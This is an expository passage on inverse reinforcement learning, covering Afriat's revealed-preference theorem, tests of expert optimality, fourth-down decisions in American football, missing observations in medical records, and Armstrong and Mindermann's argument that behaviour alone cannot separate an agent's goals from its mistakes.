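Economists have long had such a test for consumers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the central result, Afriat's 1967 theorem. The data are the prices of several goods on different days and the amounts a shopper bought each day. The shopper is a utility maximiser if some utility function exists under which each day's purchase was the best the budget allowed.

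For example, suppose that apples cost 2 dollars and pears 1 dollar on Monday, and the shopper spends 10 dollars on 4 apples and 2 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends 10 dollars on 2 apples and 4 pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only 8 dollars on Monday, so the shopper apparently prefers Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would have cost only 8 dollars on Tuesday, which implies the opposite. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both choices. The shopper has made the same kind of error as the courier who takes the park route only when it is slow.

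Afriat proved that ruling out such cycles, of any length, is enough. If there are none, then for each day $k$, with prices $\alpha_k$ and purchase $\beta_k$, one can find a utility level $\phi_k$ and a positive number $\lambda_k$, the value of an extra dollar that day, such that

$$\phi_j - \phi_k \le \lambda_k\, \alpha_k^\top(\beta_j - \beta_k) \quad \text{for all days } j \text{ and } k.$$

In words, no purchase is better than another by more than its extra cost justifies. A linear program can check this quickly. Krishnamurthy points out that the utility must increase with every good, which excludes trivial cases such as a constant utility, under which any purchase is optimal. This assumption serves the same purpose as fixing the minute at $-1$.

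Unlike classical IRL, the revealed-preference approach first tests whether any permitted reward fits the expert's behaviour. It also lets the observer vary the conditions the expert faces. In Krishnamurthy's main example, the observer controls a drone and varies its manoeuvres to find out whether an adversary's radar is optimising something. The monograph also covers how to design a radar that hides its utility from such an observer, so a failed test may reflect deception instead of poor judgement.

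### Comparing an expert's strategies with each other

In the courier's case, the observer knows every route and how long it takes. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) gives a test for an observer who knows much less. The experts in the paper gather evidence before deciding, like a factory inspector who measures a part repeatedly until ready to pass or reject it. Each measurement costs something, and so does a wrong verdict. The observer sees the verdict and knows whether the part was sound, but doesn't know the gauge readings or how accurate the gauge is.

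A truly optimal inspector has the lowest expected cost of all possible strategies. The observer cannot check this, because there are infinitely many strategies and the inspector has shown only a few. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy therefore use at least two environments in which verdicts have different costs but the gauge and the cost of measuring stay the same. Let $\mu_m$ be the strategy that the inspector uses in environment $m$, $s_m$ the unknown costs of verdicts there, and $J$ the total expected cost. The inspector passes if some choice of verdict costs gives

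$$\min_{n}\, J(\mu_n, s_m) = J(\mu_m, s_m) \quad \text{in every environment } m.$$

Each strategy has to do at least as well in its own environment as the strategies from the other environments would do there.

The observer doesn't see the strategies themselves, only how often each verdict follows each true state. Two conditions turn these frequencies into a test. One is "no improving action switches". Among all the parts that received verdict $a$, no other verdict $b$ would have been cheaper on average:

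$$\sum_x p_m(x \mid a)\,\big(s_m(x,a) - s_m(x,b)\big) \le 0.$$

The other condition is "no improving action cycles". Write $\tilde G_{n,m}$ for the lowest average verdict cost in environment $m$ that one could reach using only the information in the verdicts from environment $n$. Then for every cycle of environments $m_1, \dots, m_I$, with $m_{I+1} = m_1$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{I} \big(\tilde G_{m_{i+1},m_i} - \tilde G_{m_i,m_i}\big) \ge 0.$$

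Swapping strategies between environments therefore cannot lower the total. This requirement is a version of Afriat's condition that the economists Caplin and Dean worked out in 2015 for decisions under uncertainty. The cost of measuring cancels because swapping strategies around a cycle changes how much measuring happens in each environment, but not the total amount. Suitable costs exist exactly when both conditions hold, and a computer can search for them efficiently because the conditions are convex in the costs.

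The general version still allows trivial solutions. If every verdict has the same cost whatever the state of the part, both conditions hold for any behaviour. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy impose stricter conditions in two special cases. In the inspector's problem, which statisticians call sequential hypothesis testing, a correct verdict has zero cost, a wrong one must have a positive cost, and each measurement has a cost of 1. The observer also needs to know the average number of measurements. In the second case, where an expert searches several places for a hidden target, they fix the cost of searching the first place at 1 and require each strategy to have a strictly lower cost in its own environment than the other strategies.

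As an invented example of the stricter version, suppose an inspector takes 2 measurements per toy and is wrong 30% of the time, but takes 5 per aircraft part and is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose also that both kinds of error are equally common and equally bad, and that an error is as bad as $L$ extra measurements. For toys, the inspector's strategy is at least as good as the one used for aircraft parts if $0.3L + 2 \le 0.1L + 5$, so $L$ must be at most 15. For aircraft parts, $L$ must be at least 15. Both conditions can be met, so the inspector passes. If the error rate on aircraft parts were 35%, the inspector would fail, because no positive $L$ could justify the three extra measurements. Because $L$ can differ freely between the two products, this test is more lenient than the courier's, in which $v$ had to be the same every day.

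All of this assumes exact frequencies. With a finite number of trials, an optimal expert may fail by bad luck and a poor one may pass by good luck. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy bound both risks by how close the result was. Let $\varepsilon_2$ be the smallest change in the observed frequencies (as a sum of squares) that would turn a pass into a fail, and let $K_{x,m}$ be the number of trials with true state $x$ in environment $m$. Then

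$$P(\text{not optimal} \mid \text{pass}) \le g\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\sum_{x,m} 1/K_{x,m}}\right),$$

where $g$ depends on the numbers of trials, states and environments. The bound for an optimal expert who fails has the same form, with the smallest change that would turn the fail into a pass. A narrow pass is therefore weak evidence, and spreading the same number of trials over more environments weakens it further. The bounds assume that the expert was as likely as not to be optimal beforehand, and they need enough data to apply: in a simulation with 100 environments, more than about 1,000 trials in each.

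In these bounds, "optimal" only means that the expert would pass the test if the frequencies were known exactly. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy say explicitly that the observer can at best identify optimality relative to the expert's own observed choices. An inspector who misreads the gauge in the same way on both production lines can pass, because the test never compares the inspector's choices with a strategy that reads the gauge properly. More trials would not help, though more environments might. Their simulations don't show how often the test catches poor experts, since the simulated experts were all optimal by design. In the examples with three environments, the true costs were always among those that fitted. In the example with 100 environments, a single best estimate of the costs was within about 4% of the truth.

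They also mention that the test extends to nearly optimal experts by allowing each strategy a shortfall of up to $\varepsilon$, such as the three minutes in the courier example.

### Where people agree on the score

Testing whether an expert is optimal is easier when everyone agrees on what the expert should be trying to achieve. In American football, a team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball 10 yards. On fourth down the coach can "go for it", but if the attempt fails, the opponent gets the ball on the spot. The safer alternative is to kick, either for a field goal worth three points or to push the opponent further back. Coaches face this choice often, there are careful records of what happens, and the aim is clearly to win.

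Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, tested whether football teams make the choices that maximise their chances of winning. There was good reason to expect that they would, because coaches earned about 3 million dollars a year on average, more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year, and anyone could copy a rival's better decisions. Romer took 732 games from 1998 to 2000 and used only the first quarter, when the score and the clock matter least, to estimate how many points each position on the field was worth to the team with the ball. On fourth down, teams so rarely tried for a first down instead of kicking that he had to estimate the value of trying from third-down plays.

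Teams went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better on average, but they kicked on 959 of the 1,068 where going for it was better. Random mistakes around a sensible policy would not be so one-sided, so these results count against behavioural models that treat errors as noise.

The clearest case is a fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line, where teams kicked a field goal all nine times. A field goal is almost certain to bring three points, and a touchdown attempt has about a three-sevenths chance of bringing seven, so the immediate points are equal on average. But a failed touchdown attempt leaves the opponent near its own goal line. Romer calculated that trying for the touchdown would be worthwhile even with an 18% chance of success, and that it would raise the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points.

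This shows that coaches were poor at maximising the chance of winning, but they may have wanted more than to win. Romer leaves open whether they pursued a more complex objective or failed to maximise the one they had. He told Scientific American that teams should be far more aggressive "if the goal is to win football games".

Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, instead assumed that coaches' decisions were optimal and used games from 2014 to 2022 to estimate the attitude to risk that would make them so. In their model, a coach judges each option by a chosen quantile of its possible results instead of the average. A coach with a quantile of 0.3 judges options by how they would turn out on a fairly bad day, and one with 0.7 by how they would turn out on a fairly good day. For example, with four yards to go at the 38-yard line, a coach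 with a low quantile would prefer to punt, one with a higher quantile would prefer a field goal, and one with a still higher quantile would prefer to go for it.

Low quantiles fitted the coaches best. Coaches took more risks in the opponent's half of the field than in their own, and more in recent seasons than in earlier ones. In their own half, the typical estimate for every coach was no more adventurous than a policy that maximises average points. Caution was also associated with worse results: after adjusting for team strength and field position, a quantile 0.1 higher was associated with about 0.08 more points per fourth down, although this relationship explained less than 5% of the variation. Sandholtz and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Yam and Lopez that excessive caution loses each team about 0.4 wins a year.

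Risk preference describes the coaches' behaviour quite well, but it is hard to say that it explains their decisions. When Sandholtz and colleagues divided the field positions into three or more groups, each with its own quantile, the best divisions all fitted the data equally well because there are only three actions to explain, so they had to use just two groups. This is a milder form of the single-environment problem. They also applied their method to a computer model that recommends whatever maximises the chance of winning at every field position. The method rated the model, like the coaches, as more tolerant of risk in the opponent's half, so at least some of the apparent difference in coaches' preferences may come from the method or the data.

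When their teams were far behind late in the game, coaches made choices much like the model's, which is some evidence against the idea that they don't know better. They may have been able to make such choices all along but feared blame for a failed gamble. However, a losing team has little to gain from a kick, so the right choice may have been easier to see. The choices alone fit either explanation, which is an example of the general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers.

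Sandholtz and colleagues describe later research which found that the statistical models used to judge coaches had favored going for it too often. Teams that go for it tend to be those more likely to succeed, which makes the gamble look better than it would be for an average team. The records also round distances, so two inches and 71 inches to go can both appear as one yard. A coach who goes for it at two inches and kicks at 71 therefore looks inconsistent in the data, though both decisions may be right. Correcting for these problems matters most for close calls and is unlikely to overturn a case like the two-yard one, where the estimated chance of success was more than double what the team needed. The later studies still found coaches too cautious overall.

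### When the record leaves something out

The rounding problem can also make an optimal expert fail the cross-environment test. Suppose the courier considers the park worth 12 extra minutes of travel in sunshine and none in rain. On a wet day the courier takes A even though B takes only 14 minutes, and on a sunny market day the courier takes B even though it takes 20. Both choices are optimal, but if the record omits the weather, together they form the one pattern that fails the test.

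*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors correctly give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the database omits blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors are wrong 25% of the time. The analyst could blame either the doctors or the database, depending on which they trust more. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors, and estimate how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to be near-optimal.

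Their method has two stages. It first fits an ordinary reward $\bar r$, shared by all patients, to the recorded data. It then freezes that reward and gives each patient $n$ a personal adjustment:

$$r(z_n, x, a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k} \kappa(x, \mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

$x$ is the recorded state, and each $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is a bump that is high near a point $\mu_k$ and fades with distance, so an adjustment only affects similar states. The method looks for adjustments $z_n$ that make the actions look near-optimal while keeping the sum of their absolute values small. The average of that sum is the measure of missing information. The shared reward must stay frozen so that the adjustments explain only what the recorded data cannot. The height of the bumps must also be fixed, or the method could shrink every $z_n$ by making the bumps taller.

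Benac and colleagues tried this on simulated navigation, a cancer-treatment simulator and real intensive-care records, where the decision was how to treat low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks they hid the information that told the expert which way to turn. In the other two they hid some of the recorded variables. Accuracy is the share of the expert's actions that the learned policy matched, and for navigation it covers only the places where the hidden information mattered:

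| Task | Information available to the method | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate turns | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
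| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The size of the adjustment closely tracks the amount of missing information. Two linked turns depend on a single hidden fact, as one turn does, so they need about the same adjustment as one turn, while two separate turns need more than twice as much. In intensive care, adding variables that carry little information about treatment barely changed the adjustment, but adding all the variables cut it by more than half. The method can also show where information is missing. In the cancer simulator, the largest adjustments fell near the months when ordinary IRL predicted treatment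 badly.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the method is fitted to the same decisions it then has to match. The intensive-care version has 30 bumps and four possible treatments, so each hospital stay gets 120 adjustable numbers. The penalty keeps most of them small, but a good fit was likely anyway. The method would also treat a doctor's bad habit in the same way as a missing blood test. If one doctor always gives too much fluid, the adjustments for that doctor's patients will make extra fluid look like the right choice.

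The adjustment of 5.63 for the full intensive-care data therefore measures how much information would have to be missing if the doctors were near-optimal, but it is not evidence that they were. To test whether they were, a hospital could record what doctors looked at before each decision for a sample of patients, then check whether the apparent mistakes disappear once the analysis includes that information.

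## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

A hospital that records what its doctors looked at gains information that their decisions don't contain. Collecting more decisions would be cheaper, and Christiano (2015) considered the best possible version of that plan in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Suppose an observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this problem "easy" because it leaves out every practical difficulty, but judged it still wide open.

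*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that a complete table of what an agent does in every situation is not enough to separate its goals from its mistakes without further assumptions.

### One policy, two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is the planner, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. A behavioural model such as Boltzmann rationality is an observer's guess at the planner. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$, so any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ is compatible with the observations. For a courier who takes route B, one compatible pair combines accurate beliefs with $v = 5$, and another combines the belief that route A takes 17 minutes with $v = 0$.

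By their first theorem, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner $p$ gives $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The policy therefore rules out no reward when the planner is unknown.

That planner is odd, since it describes a courier who would take B no matter what they wanted. But an ordinary false belief can have the same effect. A courier who believes that route A takes $t$ minutes takes B whenever $v > 14 - t$. Even someone who would drive an extra 100 minutes to avoid a park should take B if they believe that A takes two hours. Most observers will reply that no courier believes this. They are probably right, but they are relying on knowledge about couriers that they did not get from the route choices.

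The same gap appears in the language of probability. The chance of seeing a policy, given a reward, is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and nobody can calculate it without $P(p)$, a view of which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

### What a wrong guess can cost

An observer who can't identify the reward might still hope to find a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ruled this out for a machine that sees a distorted version of the true reward and knows nothing about the distortion. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to IRL, where the expert's behaviour is the distorted signal. Write $\text{Reg}(\pi, R)$ for the regret of a policy, which is its suboptimality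 gap under $R$. Then for any policy $\pi$ that the machine follows,

$$\max_{R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi', R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

So some reward always leaves the machine with at least half of the worst regret possible.

The proof pairs each reward $R$ with its negation $-R$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest returns that any policy can earn under $R$. A policy that earns $J$ under $R$ has regret $M - J$. Under $-R$, the best possible return is $-m$ and the same policy earns $-J$, so its regret is $J - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$ whatever $J$ is, so at least one of them is at least $(M - m)/2$. Since $M - m$ is also the largest regret any policy can have under $R$, choosing the $R$ that maximises it gives the result.

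Suppose a robot takes over the courier's deliveries, with only routes A and B open, and its designer knows only that $v$ lies between $-6$ and 14. Route B could be up to 10 minutes better than A or up to 10 minutes worse. A robot that always takes the same route risks losing 10 minutes' worth of value a day. Choosing the route by coin toss each morning cuts the worst-case average loss to 5 minutes' worth a day, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

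The bound also covers a robot that copies the courier exactly, since the courier's own return may be far below the best achievable. But this is a worst-case result, and it gives no reason to think the worst reward is likely. The result was also not new, and in the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer of an earlier draft pointed to the theorem in Everitt and colleagues and advised putting more weight on the part about simplicity.

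### Why simplicity does not help

Theorems of this kind usually matter little once we prefer simple hypotheses. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but we still choose the line. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this preference does not solve the problem for IRL. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K_L(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program in the computer language $L$ that outputs a description of $x$.

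Three strange pairs, which they call degenerate, are compatible with any policy $\pi$:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the courier | A robot that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and takes B regardless | Has no reason to prefer any route |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Wants only to do whatever the courier does | Copies the courier |
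| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Hates taking B and takes it every time | Takes any route except B |

The greedy pair uses the reward that makes any expert look optimal, with one point added everywhere.

To see why these pairs are simple, start from any compatible pair $(p, R)$, including the true one. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Therefore

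$$K_L(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K_L(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K_L(p, R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of those bits of code. The true explanation cannot be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

Reversing the true explanation takes even less extra code. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ does with its negative. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, so the reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour. A courier who likes parks, dislikes delay and chooses well behaves just like one who dislikes parks, enjoys delay and always picks the worst available route by those preferences. Two minus signs turn a program for one explanation into a program for the other. A robot that maximised the reversed reward would take route C, the 20-minute one with no park.

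Opposite rewards can explain the same action without such a perverse planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites for this hand, but neither makes her call foolish.

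So far this shows that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair a human would find reasonable is considerably more complex, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of each effect. The degenerate pairs don't need these details, because they describe the person as making either no mistakes at all or the worst possible choice at every step. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, between cultures and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, so specifying a reasonable pair requires judgments that the policy doesn't determine.

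The first theorem, the regret bound and the compatibility of the degenerate pairs hold for any choice of language. The two results about simplicity hold only if $L$ is "reasonable", meaning that manipulations like those above never lengthen a program by more than some constant. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the size of that constant to intuition. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes many pages to write. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the true one, but only because the designer had built it into the language. The claim that reasonable pairs are more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

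Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others.

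### Does the argument prove too much?

Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws, and that division has degenerate versions too. For example, the whole history could be written into the initial conditions, with laws that do nothing. This ambiguity is less of a problem in physics than in IRL, for two reasons. First, every version gives the same predictions, which are much of what physicists want, whereas IRL discards the planner and keeps the reward, so it depends entirely on dividing them correctly. Second, physicists do need the right division to answer what-if questions, but they can set up new initial conditions and watch the same laws act on them, while an observer can't normally give the courier new desires and watch the same planner act on those.

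A more serious objection to the conjecture is that the shortest program for the policy may work by applying the true planner to the true reward, since that is roughly how the behaviour came about. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they cannot be simpler than this program. Evidence that human biases are complicated would not weaken the objection, because a complete human policy is complicated too. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also thought that the draft had not justified its assumption about complexity, but later found the explanation in the reply convincing.

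I don't think anyone can settle this by intuition about program lengths.

Even if the objection is right, the reversed pair is only a few symbols longer than the true one, and another equally reasonable language could make the reversed pair shorter. The choice between a reward and its opposite would then depend on which language we used.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether there is a true pair to find. It challenges the assumption that human behaviour approximately maximises expected utility, citing limited mental resources, values that resist comparison and preferences that people construct. If the courier has no settled view of parks until somebody asks, there is no $v$ to recover. Christiano similarly suggested that progress in cognitive science might only tell us "Your question wasn't well defined."

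Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that people usually use IRL to mimic someone who performs a task well, that existing methods do this acceptably, and that the paper contained no experiments with humans. Christiano agrees that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He expects such a model to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

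### Why more environments are not enough

The reward is also ambiguous when the expert is optimal, but observing the expert in more environments reduces that ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities determines the reward except for harmless differences such as scale. For the courier, a second travel time for route B narrowed $v \ge 4$ to a range from 4 to 10.

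This does not carry over to an expert whose planner is unknown. An observer can treat any collection of environments as one large task in which each state also records its environment. The courier's choices across all of them then form a single policy, and the first theorem applies to that policy as before.

Yet closing route A did expose the courier who thought it took 17 minutes. This worked because the observer assumed the courier knew how long the diversion took. Without that assumption, a courier with $v = 5$ might have taken the 12-minute diversion believing it took five minutes. The cross-environment test therefore depends on assumptions about what stays the same, or stays accurate, when the environment changes.

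### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. A normative assumption concerns the planner, the reward or both, and it favours some planner-reward pairs over others that predict the same behaviour, so observing the behaviour cannot confirm the assumption. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions.

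Some assumptions that help separate goals from mistakes are very weak. One is that the courier is better at getting what they want than at avoiding it, which rules out the reversed pair, where the courier has the opposite goal and consistently acts against it. Another is that the courier is telling the truth when they say that route A takes 17 minutes. This has to be assumed because speech is also behaviour. A complete policy includes the answer to every question, so a sufficiently strange planner can explain any answer. Most observers would assume that the courier is honest about travel times, but they should be more careful with expressions of pleasure or regret, since someone who thanks an aunt for a jumper may not want it.

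Other assumptions specify how the person plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning a little way ahead, acting, and then planning again. With this model, a system can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it.

An observer could also look inside the agent. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and so whether she wanted the money. But the observer would have to assume that a variable named "cards" represents the cards, and the equivalent assumption about a human brain is much harder to make.

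An observer who knows the planner can still infer rewards from irrational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its move reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer which one is larger.

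Learning a reward from people's comparisons between options, as developers do when they train language models on human feedback, requires a similar assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note that this always involves a model of how people form preferences, even if nobody states it. They studied whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in a way that fits the model better, instead of changing the model to fit the people.

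### Learning the expert's biases from data

Christiano explained why the usual methods cannot learn an expert's mistakes from the data. In machine learning, a model is judged by its accuracy, and a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a machine must discard some of the behaviour, but accuracy cannot be used to decide which parts, because an accurate model reproduces good and bad decisions alike. Christiano therefore calls the model of the person's errors "the main affair".

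*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a learner can infer with a few general assumptions. It represented the planner as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network is structured like a standard algorithm for finding optimal policies, but training can make it plan in other ways. The same training process can adjust the planner, the reward or both until together they reproduce the demonstrator's choices.

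Shah and colleagues first assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah said that this has no exact formal meaning. A rule that plans one way in one room and differently in the next is technically still a single planner, so the assumption relies on a bias towards simple planners, which neural networks tend to have. The assumption also does not rule out the reversed pair, so they needed a further assumption and tried two.

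One assumption was that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. The method trains the planner on those tasks, freezes it, and then infers the rewards in the others. An observer could do something like this with the courier by offering a bonus for speed large enough to outweigh any preference for a park. If the courier still takes B, they must believe that it is faster, and lengthening B until they switch would reveal the 17 minutes. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, mentioned that economists can pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are exactly twice as good as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. This approach therefore also makes an assumption about the planner, namely that it maximises expected utility.

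The alternative assumption was that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Under this assumption, the method first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks. It then adjusts the planner and the reward together to fit the demonstrator, in the hope that the planner will not drift too far from its starting point.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal. The others planned only a short way ahead, were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed, or overvalued immediate rewards (with or without anticipating this). Each also had a version with random noise, which made 12 in all. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the one that used known rewards had them for 7,000. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn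 by pursuing the inferred reward:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than either standard assumption, but when learning did not start from an optimal planner, the inferred reward was about as useful as a random one. Yet these runs predicted behaviour best. On grids with the same rewards but different walls, they predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the runs that started from an optimal planner. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the worse reward.

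Using a neural network as the planner also lowered some scores. All the methods in the table used one, including those that assumed a fixed type of demonstrator. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator was 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner also did better on every biased demonstrator without random noise, but it failed badly on some of the noisy ones, scoring 8.7% on the Boltzmann-rational agent. Shah and colleagues concluded that agents would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and using what is already known about them.

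Better networks should reduce the loss from approximate planning, but they would not remove the need for the extra assumptions. Most of the simulated demonstrators satisfied the assumption of near-optimality, so the experiment gives little evidence about experts who are far from optimal, or about real people, whose biases may differ from one task to the next.

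## Choosing a model of the expert's errors

Most observers have to choose the behavioural model themselves because, unlike Shah and colleagues, they don't have thousands of demonstrations with known rewards. The usual options are perfect optimality, random noise around good choices, and a specific bias such as short-sightedness or a false belief. All three can fit the same demonstrations but imply different rewards.

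### The courier who takes B four days out of five

When only routes A and B are open, a courier takes B on 80% of days even though it is 4 minutes slower. As before, the value the courier places on the park is $v = 4$ if we assume optimality and $v = 4 + \ln(4)/\beta$ if we assume Boltzmann rationality. The second formula gives 5.4 for $\beta = 1$ and 9.5 for $\beta = 0.25$, because a noisier courier must like the park more to take B this often.

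The two Boltzmann estimates lead to different decisions. If B takes 7 minutes longer than A, a robot that uses $v = 5.4$ takes A and a robot that uses $v = 9.5$ takes B. The observer can also watch what the courier does on such days. The log-odds of B over A are $\beta(v - \text{gap})$, so the courier should take B on 17% of 7-minute days if $\beta$ is 1, and on 65% if it is 0.25. Data from two different gaps are enough to solve for $\beta$ and $v$ if the courier is Boltzmann-rational and knows the travel times.

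For the mistaken courier, who thinks that A takes 17 minutes, the log-odds become $\beta(v + 7 - \text{gap})$. The table shows the value of $v$ that fits the 80% figure under each assumption:

| Assumed reliability | $v$ if the courier knows the travel times | $v$ if the courier thinks A takes 17 minutes | Predicted use of B at a 7-minute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4 | −3 | 0% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 5.4 | −1.6 | 17% |
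| $\beta = 0.46$ | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 9.5 | 2.5 | 65% |

Watching the courier at more gaps shows which row is right, but not which of the two columns for $v$. If the courier has the false belief, a $\beta$ of 0.46 and no interest in parks, the ordinary Boltzmann model will fit perfectly with $v = 7$. Adjusting $\beta$ does not help, because whenever the courier takes B more than half the time at a 4-minute gap, the Boltzmann estimate of $v$ is above 4 for every positive $\beta$. An observer can infer $v = 0$ only by including the false belief in the model.

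### Models with named biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built models of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats errors as noise could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their simulated agents could have false beliefs, which they updated as they saw more of their surroundings. They could also discount hyperbolically, so that a reward $d$ steps away counts for only $1/(1 + kd)$ of its value. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, such an agent takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is worth only 55 today. But it prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, because they are worth about 3.4 and 3.2 dollars today. When day 30 arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the 100.

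A time-inconsistent agent can be "Naive", meaning it does not foresee that it will change its mind, or "Sophisticated", meaning it does. In one example, Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, who is Sophisticated, has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Alice's path is inefficient whether she wanted the cafe or the donuts, so a model without time inconsistency has to treat it as noise.

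To infer what an agent wants, Evans and colleagues considered many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each given the agent's path. In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts, while the full model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. That probability rose when the researchers assigned high noise a lower prior probability. False beliefs could also explain an agent's path. For example, an agent whose route included a closed noodle shop may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

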